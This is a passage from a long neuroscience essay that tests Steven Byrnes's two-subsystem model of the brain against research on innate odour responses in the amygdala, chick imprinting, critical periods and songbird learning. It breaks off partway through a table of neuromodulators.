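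The learning that follows fits Byrnes's model well. Schiavo and colleagues found that cortical responses in virgin mice broadened while the mice lived with a litter. When the researchers played artificial calls during this period, the neurons and the mice's behaviour adjusted to the timing of those calls. Silencing the auditory cortex prevented the mice from learning about specific features of the calls, whereas the oxytocin system helped them learn to retrieve pups in general.

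Oxytocin comes from the hypothalamus, including the paraventricular nucleus. According to *Oxytocin neurons enable social transmission of maternal behaviour*, this nucleus does not respond directly to pup calls in virgins. It becomes active during particular experiences while a virgin lives with a mother and her pups, at times when abandoned pups are calling. The auditory cortex responds more and more strongly to the calls until the virgin begins to retrieve pups. Byrnes's model would treat this oxytocin as a supervisory signal from the Steering Subsystem that makes the cortex learn about whatever sounds are present when it arrives.

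The innate preference would then make the right sounds easier to learn. Its effect on the virgins' behaviour is still awkward for Claim 1, because even a slight advantage in detecting lost pups is better than chance. To settle the matter, researchers would need to raise females that had never heard a pup call and check whether they still responded more to the typical ones. If they did, and silencing their auditory cortex removed the preference, Claim 1 would be false of that patch of cortex. Byrnes could count it among the small exceptions he expects, because a preference for one rhythm gives a mouse no reason to care about pups, and the motive to fetch them would still have to come from somewhere else.

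## Are innate fears and social responses wired through the amygdala and the smell pathways?

A laboratory mouse avoids the smell of a fox the first time it encounters one. The mouse has had no chance to learn about foxes, so Claim 1 is consistent with this avoidance only if the behaviour doesn't depend on the cortex, striatum or cerebellum. In several experiments, however, the avoidance depended on the amygdala, which Byrnes divides between the cortex and the striatum.

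### Several nuclei under one name

The amygdala consists of nuclei, or clusters of neurons, that early anatomists grouped because they lie side by side. *Amygdala-cortical collaboration in reward learning and decision making* divides it into basolateral, central and medial parts. Researchers who study smell also distinguish a cortical part on the brain's surface. The basolateral and cortical nuclei develop mainly from the pallium, the embryonic tissue that gives rise to the cortex, while the central and medial nuclei develop mainly from the subpallium, which gives rise to the striatum.

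Byrnes assigns the amygdala to the Learning Subsystem because of this origin. He holds that everything cortex-like or striatum-like learns from scratch, including the amygdala. His *I'm confused about innate smell neuroanatomy* (2023) describes parts of the amygdala as dozens or hundreds of small trained models, each of which learns when a particular reaction, such as releasing digestive enzymes, is due. These models are examples of what he calls Thought Assessors.

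The argument from origin assumes that all tissue of a given origin works the same way, which the smell experiments call into question. Byrnes knew the basolateral and central nuclei best, and he admits he extended his view of them to the medial nucleus without knowing much about it. He calls this a problematic thing to do with such a mixed collection of cells.

### Where the order in smell is lost

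Each sensory neuron in the main lining of a mouse's nose carries one type of odour receptor. Several thousand neurons with the same receptor send their fibres to a glomerulus, a small ball of connections in the olfactory bulb at the front of the brain. There they contact 40 to 50 neurons that relay the signal onward. Each receptor's glomerulus lies in roughly the same place in every individual, so fox odour excites the same relay neurons in every mouse.

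Up to this point, innate fear of a smell poses no difficulty for Byrnes. Claim 4 is about learned concepts, whereas the relay neurons for fox odour have a fixed place, so the genome could connect them to a fear circuit. The problem is that these neurons send most of their known fibres to regions that Byrnes counts as learners, mainly the piriform cortex and the amygdala. Signals from most other senses reach the amygdala only after passing through the thalamus and often the cortex as well.

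According to *Electrical Resonance in the θ Frequency Range in Olfactory Amygdala Neurons*, the fibres from each glomerulus spread diffusely through the piriform cortex, so the bulb's map is lost there. In the cortical amygdala, the fibres from each glomerulus end in a patch whose position is much the same in every animal, and glomeruli in the upper (dorsal) part of the bulb contribute disproportionately.

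The piriform cortex behaves as Claim 1 predicts. Choi and colleagues (2011) made an arbitrary set of piriform neurons in mice sensitive to light, so that they could activate those neurons without any odour. The mice learned to flee when the activation had been paired with a shock and to approach when it had been paired with a reward. The neurons had no innate meaning, and the mice's response to them depended on experience.

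### Mice that lost their fear of foxes

Kobayakawa and colleagues (2007) engineered mice that lacked the sensory neurons supplying the dorsal part of the olfactory bulb. As *Neural Circuitry for Stress Information of Environmental and Internal Odor Worlds* recounts, these mice showed no fear of trimethylthiazoline, a compound in fox odour. They learned to fear it when the researchers paired it with an injection of lithium chloride, which makes mice feel ill, so they could still detect it. They could also distinguish pentanal from hexanal, two structurally similar compounds.

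Innate and learned responses to the same smell therefore depend on different parts of the bulb. The mice could still recognise the odour through their surviving glomeruli, but they didn't fear it without training. This supports Byrnes's argument that an innate reaction needs its own fixed pathway from the senses. The experiment didn't show where that pathway goes beyond the bulb.

Root and colleagues (2014), in *The participation of cortical amygdala in innate, odour-driven behaviour*, reported that the connection from the olfactory bulb to the cortical amygdala is necessary for both innate avoidance of odours and innate attraction to them. *The smell of fear*, a review of research on fox odour, describes two of their tests. When the researchers silenced the fibres running from the dorsal bulb to the cortical amygdala, mice avoided the fox odour less and froze less. When they used light to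 activate neurons towards the front of the cortical amygdala, mice avoided the light and froze much as they do when they smell the odour.

In the second test, activating the cortical amygdala produced the behaviour with no fox odour for the brainstem to recognise, so the region does more than keep the animal alert while the brainstem recognises the fox. The silencing result alone could not have ruled out that explanation. A useful response that the mouse had no opportunity to learn thus appears to pass through tissue that Byrnes classes as cortex. The preference of virgin mice for typical pup calls was a milder problem of the same kind, because it had little effect on their behaviour.

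### An odour code without good or bad

Iurilli and Datta (2017) made the first systematic recordings in living mice from the posterolateral cortical amygdala, which researchers link to innate responses. *Labeled as Innate, but Not Innately Labeled* (2017), a commentary on their work, notes that the neurons did not preferentially encode whether an odour was attractive or aversive, though such a preference might be expected if the region makes mice approach some odours and avoid others. The activity was also similar to what Iurilli and Datta recorded in the piriform cortex, even though Simons Foundation's *Surprising Codes for Innate Behavior* describes the input to the amygdala region as orderly and the input to the piriform cortex as scattered. Datta Lab's *How are Odors Linked to Innate Behaviors?* (2017) concludes that the mechanism linking odours to innate behaviours is probably much more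 complicated than the laboratory had thought.

At first sight, this finding supports Byrnes's view. If each odour activates a scattered set of cells, and nothing marks the cells that respond to dangerous odours, the genome has no obvious way to connect those cells to fear, so the code looks like input for a learning system.

Howe, Chan and colleagues (2026), in *Control of innate olfactory valence by segregated cortical amygdala circuits*, tried to reconcile the recordings with Root's results. They suspected that Iurilli and Datta had recorded mostly from the middle of the region and had presented each odour too briefly, for two seconds, whereas mice show attraction and avoidance over minutes. So they imaged 345 neurons near the front and back of the region in 13 mice and presented each of six odours twenty times in a row, for five seconds each time. Two of the odours normally attract mice,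 two repel them and two are neutral.

The neurons' activity still showed no sign of whether an odour was attractive or repellent. About a third of the neurons responded to just one odour, a tenth responded to two, and most responded to none. A computer program could identify the odour from the combined activity of many cells, but it was no more likely to confuse two repellent odours than to confuse a repellent one with an attractive one. Similar proportions of neurons at the front and back responded to each odour. However, the mice had their heads fixed during imaging and showed no reliable attraction or avoidance, so the recordings may have missed activity that occurs when a mouse is free to flee.

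Stimulation had very different results. Light at the front of the region made mice avoid the part of the arena where it came on, and light at the back drew them towards it. The researchers then labelled a few hundred cells that had responded to fox odour and activated only those at one end of the region. Activating the ones at the back attracted mice, even though fox odour repels them.

Howe and colleagues explain this by where the cells send their signals. Cells that project to the medial amygdala are more common at the front, and those that project to the nucleus accumbens are more common at the back. When they silenced the cells projecting to the medial amygdala, mice avoided fox odour less but were still attracted to 2-phenylethanol, which smells of roses. Silencing the cells projecting to the accumbens abolished the attraction to 2-phenylethanol but did not change the avoidance of fox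 odour.

Fox odour activates cells of both kinds, and nobody has shown how the brain produces avoidance from that mixture. The connections may have some order that recordings of a few hundred cells can't detect. But whatever the code is, the silencing experiments show that the region's outputs affect how mice behave towards an odour they had never smelled. That evidence is stronger than the failure to find a pattern in a sample of neurons.

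The attraction result is in one way the more damaging, because the cells it depends on start in tissue that Byrnes calls cortex and end in tissue that he calls striatum, both of which belong to the Learning Subsystem. The connection to the accumbens may not account for the whole effect, though. The same cells also send strong branches to the olfactory tubercle, a neighbouring region that receives smell signals directly, and silencing the cells silenced those branches too. However, Byrnes provisionally counts the tubercle as striatum as well.

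### A neighbouring nucleus that follows what was learned

Part of the cortical amygdala does seem to learn. Shiotani, Tanisumi and colleagues (2026), in *Encoding of odor information and reward anticipation in anterior cortical amygdaloid nucleus*, recorded 276 neurons next to the region that Howe's team studied. Seven thirsty mice had learned to fetch water from a port after one odour and to stay where they were after another. When the mice smelled the water odour, 120 of the neurons became more active, and on average these cells began to respond more strongly to it than to the other odour about half a second after it appeared.

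The researchers had trained some of the mice with the odours swapped. Their neurons responded in much the same way to whichever odour meant water, so the activity followed the learned meaning and not the chemical. This doesn't prove that the nucleus stores what the mice learned, because half a second is long enough for signals to arrive from other parts of the cortex, and Shiotani and colleagues think such signals contribute. Learned responses in the hypothalamus are ambiguous in the same way.

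*Human Primary Olfactory Amygdala Subregions Form Distinct Functional Networks* describes the cortical amygdala as serving innate responses and probably learned ones too. The two are hard to separate in people. *Single-neuron representations of odours in the human brain* reports that odour-sensitive amygdala neurons fired more for odours that the participants liked. But adults may have learned to like coffee or dislike fish, so the result doesn't show that the amygdala supplied these preferences.

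### Pheromones and the medial amygdala

Many of a mouse's social responses begin in the vomeronasal organ, a separate structure in the nose that detects some predator odours as well as pheromones, chemicals that affect other animals of the same species. Its sensory neurons connect to the accessory olfactory bulb, which lies behind the main one. According to *Subpopulations of Projection Neurons in the Olfactory Bulb*, relay neurons in the accessory bulb send fibres to the medial amygdala, the posteromedial part of the cortical amygdala, and the bed nucleus of the stria terminalis. The medial amygdala connects to the parts of the hypothalamus that control mating, attack and defence.

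The medial amygdala also receives signals from the main bulb, in a separate surface layer. Fox odour can therefore reach it directly or through the cortical amygdala. *Olfactory Evaluation in Alzheimer’s Disease Model Mice*, a review of how rodents use smell, gives the medial amygdala a key role in innate fear and in the preference for odours of the opposite sex. It describes the basolateral amygdala as only regulating innate fear, but as essential for associating odours with rewards or illness. It also links the medial amygdala to memory for particular encounters with an odour, so innate wiring there may coexist with some learning.

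Byrnes can accommodate the pheromone route more easily than the fox odour route. His *Excerpts from my neuroscience to-do list* (2025) lists the bed nucleus of the stria terminalis among the parts of the Steering Subsystem that matter for social behaviour. If he is right, pheromone signals reach the Steering Subsystem one step after the accessory bulb, without passing through a learner. The medial amygdala would then not be needed to explain how an untaught male responds to a female's scent, although it could still contribute.

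None of this carries over directly to people. As Byrnes understands it, the human vomeronasal system is vestigial and no longer connects to anything, though he notes that researchers dispute this. The innate part of human social behaviour probably relies on other signals.

### Byrnes's search for another route

Byrnes's model requires a separate copy of the smell signals to go to the Steering Subsystem, but he couldn't find one. Textbooks described the olfactory bulb's connections to the cortex, and the literature on innate responses to smell repeatedly implicated the medial amygdala.

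Byrnes considered several possible explanations. A 2018 rat study by Cristina Russo and colleagues appeared to show fibres running straight from the olfactory bulb to the arcuate nucleus of the hypothalamus. But the cells contained ghrelin, the hunger hormone, and seemed to be involved in responses to food. One sentence in the study also seemed to contradict this finding, and Byrnes knew of no other report of such a connection in mammals. He estimated the chances of two possibilities that could both be true. He gave a 50% chance that direct connections exist from the bulb to the hypothalamus or brainstem, and a 60% chance that a closer look at the medial amygdala would lead him to move it to the Steering Subsystem.

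He later added a third idea. The medial amygdala and the olfactory tubercle resemble the striatum, which he thinks runs a simple learning algorithm with a single layer and no random mixing of inputs. Such a circuit might start as a relay that passes each input to a matching output, and then change through learning.

This would explain how an innate signal could cross a learning region, but it changes Claim 1. If the relay's first outputs already make a mouse avoid foxes, they help the animal more often than chance would, so the region does not learn from scratch by Byrnes's definition. Its starting connections would already be useful, as people who speak of evolutionary pretraining say they are. The idea also doesn't cover the cortical amygdala, which resembles cortex. Howe and colleagues found that 80% of its neurons use glutamate, the main excitatory transmitter, whereas most neurons in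 the striatum are inhibitory.

Byrnes's preferred answer is now the necklace glomeruli, a chain of unusual glomeruli in the rodent bulb. He learned of them from a 2016 thesis by Taralyn Tan, which reports that they connect to the medial septum and diagonal band, an area he already counted as part of the Steering Subsystem. In 2024 he also found a second claim of direct fibres from the bulb to the hypothalamus, in a 2012 paper by Bader and colleagues. By January 2026, *Two subsystems* said that the Steering Subsystem "seems to get direct access to incoming smells" through the necklace pathway, and it presented the fruit fly's two odour pathways as a parallel. In a to-do list published three months before that revision, Byrnes still described himself as "mildly confused" about innate smell.

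The necklace glomeruli are good evidence that some smells have a dedicated pathway to the Steering Subsystem, but much weaker evidence that fox odour uses it. *Heterogeneous Sensory Innervation and Extensive Intrabulbar Connections of Olfactory Necklace Glomeruli* describes a system that is highly sensitive to just a few stimuli, including carbon dioxide and the peptides guanylin and uroguanylin. Some of its inputs respond to chemicals that nobody has identified, so fox odour could be one of them. But a second pathway could at most explain the avoidance that remained when Root's and Howe's teams silenced cells in the first. It can't explain why silencing those cells weakened the response.

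An experiment could test whether Claim 1 holds for the cortical amygdala. As in the test for the lateral hypothalamus, researchers would delete the NMDA receptor from the region's neurons, but before birth, and check that this had blocked lasting changes there. They would then expose the adult mice to fox odour for the first time and, in a second group, silence the region during the exposure. If mice without the receptor avoided the odour but mice with the region silenced did not, the useful output would come from connections the region had not learned, and Claim 1 would be false of it. If mice without the receptor ignored the fox odour but responded normally to other innate threats, the region would have needed to learn something first, perhaps from spontaneous activity, and Claim 1 would survive. Claim 1 would also survive if silencing the necklace pathway abolished the avoidance and silencing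 the cortical amygdala did not, but that would contradict the existing results.

### Learned fear, and panic without an amygdala

The basolateral amygdala is a much more comfortable case for Byrnes. In fear conditioning, the tone-and-shock training that Sharpe's rats received, signals about the tone reach the basolateral amygdala from the thalamus and cortex. When a shock follows, synapses that carry those signals strengthen, so that the tone later activates the central amygdala, which triggers freezing through the brainstem. Damage to the basolateral amygdala severely disrupts both learning the fear and showing it. The cue can be almost anything, and different cues use different synapses, so the region can store many independent associations. (In rats that have recently had a positive experience, however, Abiero and colleagues found that it was no longer necessary.)

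The basolateral amygdala learns about rewards in similar detail. *Amygdala-cortical collaboration in reward learning and decision making* describes animals that learn which cue predicts which of two foods. A healthy animal that has eaten its fill of one food, or fallen ill after eating it, stops responding to that food's cue and keeps responding to the other. Animals with basolateral damage still approach food when they see a cue, but they don't adjust when one food loses its value. They seem to know that something good is coming without knowing which thing. A learned circuit that links particular cues to particular outcomes is close to what Byrnes means by a Thought Assessor, except that his assessors mostly predict bodily reactions.

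People with damage to the amygdala on both sides of the brain can still feel fear, which suggests that the amygdala is not the source of fear. Feinstein and colleagues (2013) tested three such patients, including one known as SM, who had shown no fear in earlier tests with snakes, spiders and horror films. When the patients breathed air containing 35% carbon dioxide, which produces a feeling of suffocation, all three had panic attacks. Most healthy volunteers in the same experiment did not.

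Some fear therefore doesn't need the amygdala. Feinstein and colleagues distinguish threats in the surroundings, which the patients failed to fear, from a threat that arises inside the body. Cells in the brainstem monitor carbon dioxide to control breathing, so the brainstem is a plausible source of the alarm, as Byrnes would expect. The patients still had a cortex, though, and the experiment didn't test whether their panic depended on it. It also didn't test innate fear of smells, which could use the amygdala in mice even if fear of suffocation doesn't need it in people.

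### Where the border would run

The basolateral nuclei and the piriform cortex belong in the Learning Subsystem. The central amygdala probably does too, since it helps learn to avoid odours that preceded illness, although innate connections carry the result of that learning to the brainstem. The medial amygdala fits better in the Steering Subsystem, and moving it there would change little in Byrnes's account, as the odds he gives suggest.

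The posterolateral cortical amygdala is harder to move to the Steering Subsystem, because *"Learning from scratch" in the brain* claims that the whole pallium, including this region, learns from scratch. Byrnes could treat it as one of the small exceptions he expects, like the olfactory bulb. But the bulb only relays signals, whereas activating cells in the cortical amygdala makes a mouse approach or flee. On present evidence, Claim 1 is probably false of this region.

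Avoidance is less of a problem for Claim 3. The cells that produce it act through the medial amygdala, which connects to the hypothalamus, so the hypothalamus could still supply the fear while the amygdala signals that a fox is present. Attraction, which acts through the accumbens, is a bigger problem. In Byrnes's model the accumbens learns what to expect from a cue, so an innate connection into it would amount to an expectation of something good that was neither learned from experience nor trained by a signal from the Steering Subsystem.

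Claim 4 still holds and helps explain the anatomy. The genome can attach a reaction to fox odour because the odour arrives on the same relay neurons in every mouse, and their fibres keep some of their spatial order in the cortical amygdala. In the piriform cortex, where that order disappears, the cells get their meaning from experience. A border based on how far sensory signals keep their fixed places would separate these two regions, although both grow from the pallium. If Byrnes adopted this border, he could no longer infer from a region's embryonic origin that it learns from scratch, and he would have to trace the inputs of each nucleus separately.

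## Are imprinting and critical periods innate or learned?

Within a few days of hatching, a chick follows its mother, recognizes her among other hens and calls shrilly when she disappears. It must have learned what she looks like, because the genome can't encode the appearance of one particular hen. But it doesn't have to be taught to follow, and it forms this attachment easily only in its first days. Biologists call this process filial imprinting. A critical or sensitive period is a window in which an experience has an unusually large and lasting effect. Some of the evidence on imprinting fits Byrnes's model badly, even though the process looks like what the model describes, an innate teacher instructing a learner.

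### How a chick comes to follow one hen

Chicks can prefer hen-like objects before they have seen any. *Mechanisms of avian imprinting* (Bolhuis, 1991) describes experiments in which chicks hatched in darkness and then chose between a rotating red box and a stuffed jungle fowl, a bird that resembles the chicken's wild ancestor. At about two days old they preferred the fowl, but only if researchers had put them in a running wheel, still in the dark, a day earlier. Running in the dark gives a chick no information about what hens look like, so it triggered the preference without supplying its content.

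Mark Johnson and Gabriel Horn at Cambridge then took the stuffed fowl apart to find out what attracted the chicks. The chicks preferred a whole fowl to a box covered in scraps of its skin, but not to an object that had only its head and neck. They liked a stuffed duck, and even a stuffed polecat, as much as the fowl. *Unlearned visual preferences for the head region in domestic chicks* points out that the evidence for the head's importance came mostly from tests that found no preference, and reports a new investigation that supports the head's importance.

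Chicks are also drawn to lifelike movement, such as an object that starts moving by itself or changes speed. In *Thyroid Hormone Sensitizes the Imprinting-Associated Induction of Biological Motion Preference* (2018), Miura, Aoki and colleagues trained chicks with a rotating red toy and then showed them moving points of light. The training made the chicks prefer points that moved like a walking chick, though the toy had never moved that way.

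Next the chick learns what a particular object looks like. According to *Filial Imprinting* (McCabe, 2026), fifteen minutes with a conspicuous object can produce a preference that lasts at least two days. Chicks need longer to tell apart two stuffed hens with similar plumage, and managed it after four 50-minute sessions. Early in the process, they briefly prefer something slightly different from the object they have just seen, which in nature might lead a chick to look at its mother from several sides.

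The new memory is fragile. McCabe reports an experiment in which researchers prevented chicks from getting sustained sleep from the fifth to the eleventh hour after training began. Those chicks later scored 56 on a scale where 50 means no preference and 100 means approaching only the familiar object. Chicks that rested during those hours and had their sleep disrupted afterwards scored 85.

The window for imprinting usually closes after about three days, partly because a chick that has become attached to one object avoids others and so stops learning about them. McCabe (2019), in *Visual Imprinting in Birds*, describes chicks that became attached to a second object after prolonged exposure to it, and later drifted back to the first. The capacity to learn can therefore outlast the period in which a chick readily accepts a new companion.

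### Removing the memory but not the preference

Horn, Johnson, McCabe and their colleagues traced the learning in imprinting to a small region in the roof of the chick's forebrain, the intermediate and medial mesopallium (IMM). It develops from the pallium, as the mammalian cortex does. Chicks that lost the IMM on both sides before training did not come to prefer a coloured box or cylinder they were shown. But when the training object was a stuffed fowl, the damage had only a partial effect.

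Johnson and Horn explained the difference by separating a general attraction to hens from the ability to recognise a particular hen. In 1986 they showed that chicks without an IMM still develop the general preference for a fowl over a box. The following year they exposed day-old chicks to one of two stuffed hens. Intact chicks and chicks with damage to a visual area of the forebrain later preferred the hen they had seen, but chicks without an IMM did not.

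Bolhuis reports that chicks with IMM damage could still learn a task whose only reward was a view of the imprinting object, even though they couldn't form a normal attachment to it. The reward must therefore originate outside the IMM.

The IMM also passes the three tests that separate learning from a mutable variable. It stores information about arbitrary things, including red boxes, and can store enough detail to identify an individual. Blocking its NMDA receptors prevents imprinting, which suggests that the memory is stored there, at least at first. McCabe reports that a day later, an unidentified region outside the IMM can also support the memory.

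The innate preference is harder to assign to one subsystem. It survives the loss of the IMM, but it could still depend on other parts of the Learning Subsystem. *Functional MRI of imprinting memory in awake newborn domestic chicks* links the preference for lifelike motion to the lateral septum, which Byrnes counts as part of the striatum. *Research evidence from studies on filial imprinting, attachment, and early life stress* describes a response to hens, but not to scrambled pictures, in a nucleus comparable to the mammalian medial amygdala. Both regions could receive a signal from the brainstem or hypothalamus. If silencing the lateral septum in chicks that had never seen an animal abolished the preference, Claim 1 would be false of that region.

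### A hormone that opens the window

The timing of imprinting depends partly on triiodothyronine (T3), the active form of thyroid hormone. Brain T3 levels start to rise about a week before hatching and peak just before the chick emerges, according to *Temporal hampering of thyroid hormone synthesis just before hatching*. Imprinting then raises them further by causing cells in the walls of the brain's blood vessels to convert more of the inactive hormone into T3.

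Chicks four to six days old normally can't imprint. *Suppressive Modulation of the Chick Forebrain Network for Imprinting by Thyroid Hormone* recounts that injecting the thyroid hormone T3 into the bloodstream or directly into the IMM lets them imprint within about half an hour. Caffeine did not have this effect in the original 2012 experiments, so T3 does more than make a chick alert. The hormone can't extend the imprinting window past about ten days.

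T3 affects whether the chick learns but carries no information about what it should learn, so the chick still has to see the hen. In terms of Byrnes's model, the hormone resembles a supervisory signal that reaches the learner from outside. This is slightly complicated by the rise in T3 during imprinting, because the experience that T3 makes possible also raises T3.

### A teacher and a learner, or neither?

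On the reading that favours Byrnes, innate circuits draw the chick towards heads and lifelike movement and reward it for staying close, while the IMM learns the appearance of whatever is there, usually the mother. McCabe describes a similar account, the two-process theory, which researchers developed from the chick experiments long before Byrnes wrote. Marblestone, in *Asterisk*, mentions imprinting as a case where he expects birds to have their own reward signals.

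The other reading starts from Konrad Lorenz's observation that imprinting needs no obvious reward. A red box neither feeds a chick nor warms it, but the chick becomes attached to it and grows restless when it disappears. The IMM may therefore turn familiarity directly into attraction. In one experiment that McCabe describes, researchers stimulated the IMM with electrical pulses at one of two rates for five hours, and the chicks later approached a light that flashed at the same rate. They had acquired a preference for something they had never seen, which is hard to explain if imprinting requires a rewarding object to be present.

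A defender of the model could answer that an innate circuit treats familiarity itself as good during the first days of life. The circuit would need only one signal from the IMM, showing how familiar the current scene is, and would not have to identify the neurons that represent the hen. This answer fits Claim 4, but nobody has identified such a circuit.

If an outside teacher supplies the attraction, blocking its signal while a chick looks at an object should leave the chick able to recognise the object but indifferent to it. If the IMM supplies the attraction, recognition and attachment should disappear together. One finding suggests that recognition and attachment can be separated. Chicks raised with a pattern on their walls learned faster than other chicks to choose something else over that pattern for a reward, so they could use what they knew about it without having to approach it. The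 experiment didn't test what had made the pattern attractive.

### Chicks in a world where objects teleport

Researchers can also use imprinting to test what a chick expects of objects, since it will search for the object it has imprinted on. Wood, Ullman and colleagues (2024), in *Object permanence in newborn chicks is robust against opposing evidence*, hatched chicks in darkness and raised them in chambers with screens for walls. For four days each chick saw a single virtual object that never passed behind anything. The researchers then tested whether the chicks had object permanence, the expectation that an object continues to exist when hidden.

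When a chick approached the object, two virtual screens rose from the floor and the object moved behind one of them. All eight chicks spent more of the next minute near that screen than near the other. In a harder version, a screen slid across to cover the object and then slid back with the object behind it. Seven of the eight chicks went to the correct screen. They could not have found it just by returning to where they last saw the object, because the object had vanished in the middle of the room.

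Four more chicks grew up with an object that disappeared behind one screen and always reappeared from behind the other. They saw thousands of these events and no normal ones. In the test they still waited by the screen the object had gone behind, as did four chicks raised with normal events. The groups were too small to rule out a modest difference, but the contrary evidence clearly hadn't reversed the chicks' expectation.

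Wood and colleagues suggest that the expectation develops before hatching. Retinal waves move along continuous paths, much as objects do, and a learning rule that links events close together in time could turn them into a bias towards lasting objects. In simulations they cite, networks with both the waves and the rule develop useful visual biases by themselves. A critical period might then fix the bias. This account is compatible with Claim 1, since the learner would have trained itself inside the egg.

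Byrnes offers another explanation in *Woods’ new preprint on object permanence*, which he calls a hunch. The optic tectum, or superior colliculus in mammals, might keep a map of where there is something worth approaching. When part of the scene moves, the map would move its estimate with that part. A chick with such a circuit would keep approaching a hidden object, even one concealed by a sliding screen, however often it had seen objects teleport. Byrnes could not confirm that the superior colliculus can shift its map in this way. He notes that rats without any cortex can still swim to a platform they can see.

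Wood and colleagues report that chicks raised with objects that visibly jump from place to place develop impaired object permanence. The expectation that objects persist therefore depends on some kinds of experience, which counts against a completely fixed circuit. Byrnes could treat this as calibration, like that of the barn owl's sound map. To find out which part of the brain is responsible, researchers could repeat the test on chicks without the visual areas of the pallium. The object would need to be a stuffed fowl, because chicks approach one even without an IMM.

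In 2023 Lalit Pandey, Samantha Wood and Justin Wood simulated the view from inside a chick's chamber and trained transformers, a general-purpose kind of network, on the images. The only teaching signal was the order of the images. The networks learned to recognise an object from new angles, as chicks do, which makes it more plausible that chicks learn object recognition from scratch. The experiment doesn't explain the teleporting result, because the abnormal world was as predictable as the normal one, and a learner that only tracked what usually came next should have adapted to it.

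### One closed eye

The best-studied critical period is in the visual cortex of mammals. In the 1960s David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel sewed one eye shut in young kittens. When they opened it weeks or months later, the eye was healthy, but the kittens could hardly see with it. Most neurons in the visual cortex normally respond to both eyes, but in these kittens nearly all responded only to the eye that had stayed open. The same operation had no comparable effect on adult cats. Kittens were most vulnerable between about four and eight weeks old, when closing an eye for a few days was enough to cause this change.

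Inhibitory neurons in the cortex control much of this timing. Takao Hensch and colleagues reported in 1998 that closing one eye had little effect on the cortex of mice that lacked an enzyme for making GABA. Diazepam, which strengthens GABA's inhibitory effect, restored the response to eye closure, and later work showed that it could start the critical period early in normal mice. The most important cells seem to be fast-firing inhibitory neurons that contain the protein parvalbumin. A mesh of proteins and sugars forms around these cells as the animal matures. In 2002 Tommaso Pizzorusso and colleagues found that after they dissolved the mesh in adult rats, closing one eye altered the cortex again.

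Experience also affects the timing, since animals raised in darkness stay in the critical period for longer. But the timing is partly built into the cells. Derek Southwell and colleagues (2010) transplanted inhibitory neurons from mouse embryos into the visual cortex of young mice. A second critical period began about five weeks later, when the transplanted cells reached the age at which a mouse's own inhibitory neurons trigger the first.

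Inhibition also affects the imprinting window, but not in the same way as it affects the window in mice. McCabe reports that blocking one type of GABA receptor in the IMM on the fourth day extended the imprinting window. Stimulating the same type on the first day suppressed imprinting, whereas strengthening inhibition in young mice opens their window early.

### Is a timer a kind of steering?

Byrnes's *“Learning from scratch” in the brain* lists sensitive periods among the learning algorithm's innate settings, or hyperparameters, which may change on a schedule. Such a schedule doesn't contradict Claim 1 because it isn't a useful output, and an animal whose visual cortex has just become plastic still has to learn to see.

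These settings are a problem for the model because they perform some of the functions it assigns to the Steering Subsystem. Burdakov's chemicals from the hypothalamus seemed to support the model because they control when synapses elsewhere change. But inhibitory neurons in the cortex also control when synapses change. If the hypothalamic control counts as supervision, so does the cortical control, which means some supervision comes from inside the Learning Subsystem.

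Byrnes could distinguish rewards from timers. A reward depends on what the animal has just done or thought and makes some outcomes more attractive than others, while a timer affects all the learning in its region. By this standard, the kitten's critical period is a hyperparameter, because it doesn't make the kitten want anything.

Imprinting shows the limits of this answer. The genome can't encode a description of the chick's mother, but it can time the critical period for when she is almost certain to be the nearest large moving thing. The timing and the predictable environment together therefore determine what the chick forms a lasting attachment to. This still requires an innate tendency to approach something, so Claim 3 holds, but the chick's rewards alone can't explain its attachment.

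### A song learned from a tutor

Songbirds are harder to reconcile with Claim 3. A young male zebra finch listens to an adult, usually his father, and memorises the song. He then practises for weeks, starting with a kind of babble and gradually approaching what he heard. Birds that grow up without a tutor sing abnormally, and so do birds that lose their hearing before they practise, which suggests that each bird compares his own sounds with a stored standard, the template.

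Vikram Gadagkar and colleagues (2016) looked for this comparison in adult finches. They recorded dopamine neurons in the midbrain that send signals to Area X, a part of the songbird's striatum devoted to singing. While the birds sang, the researchers played a distorting sound over one syllable on some occasions but not others. The neurons fired less after a distorted syllable and more after an undistorted one. They responded to a syllable that sounded better than expected much as dopamine neurons in other experiments respond to unexpected food.

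Kasdin and colleagues (2025) found a similar signal during natural learning. They measured dopamine in Area X while young finches practised. Dopamine rose when a bird sang a syllable more like his eventual adult version than his recent attempts had been, and fell when he sang one less like it. Versions followed by more dopamine also predicted how the song would develop. They compared each attempt with the bird's own adult song, which normally resembles the tutor's but isn't identical to it, so neither study shows directly that the neurons use a memory of the tutor's song.

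That is still the most likely explanation, and it means the reward depends on something the bird has learned. Byrnes's imaginary bird was born with a brainstem that could recognize good song, but a real finch raised by a different tutor would reward itself for different notes. Marblestone argues in *Asterisk* that the bird has an innate urge to copy older birds and that something like a Thought Assessor learns to judge how well its song matches theirs. He adds that the error signals shut down when the bird sings to a potential mate, so the effect of this judgment depends on context.

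However, a Thought Assessor needs an innate reaction to learn from, and practice provides no obvious one. In the cake example, the taste of sugar corrects the assessor at every bite, but a finch practising alone gets no comparable signal that a note was right.

Masashi Tanaka, Richard Mooney and colleagues (2018) found a possible source during the earlier phase, when the bird listens. Neurons in the periaqueductal grey, a midbrain region, became active when a young finch heard a live tutor sing, and released dopamine in HVC, a song region of the pallium. Blocking dopamine there during tutoring prevented copying. Young finches don't normally copy a song from a loudspeaker, but they did when the researchers stimulated this pathway during playback. Here a brainstem circuit marks which song to store, and the pallium stores it, as the two-part model would predict.

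The template must then last for weeks without the tutor. If it kept adapting to whatever the bird heard, it might drift towards his own early babble, and he would end up rewarding himself for singing badly. A critical period that closes before practice is far along would prevent this, so its timing in songbirds may protect the template as well as determine when the bird acquires it.

The midbrain signal during tutoring may be enough to satisfy Claim 3, which concerns only where motivation "ultimately" comes from. A stricter test would be to silence the same midbrain neurons after tutoring, while the young bird practises. If he still approached the tutor's song and his dopamine neurons still responded to better notes, the learned standard would be a source of reward without further support from the circuit that first made it rewarding. Claim 3 would then not explain what sustains the bird's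 goal.

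## Where do dopamine and the other neuromodulatory systems belong?

The songbird neurons that seem to compare a finch's notes with a remembered song have their cell bodies in the midbrain, the top part of the brainstem, but release dopamine in the forebrain. Dopamine is a neuromodulator, a chemical that changes the way many neurons respond or learn at once. Four neuromodulators matter most for Byrnes's division.

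| Neuromodulator | Main cell bodies | Main targets | One thing it changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dopamine | Two neighbouring midbrain regions, the ventral tegmental area (VTA) and the substantia nigra pars compacta (SNc) | Striatum above all, then prefrontal cortex and amygdala | Which synapses in the striatum strengthen |
| Noradrenaline | Locus coeruleus, a tiny nucleus in the pons | Nearly the whole brain, though little of the striatum | How alert the animal is |
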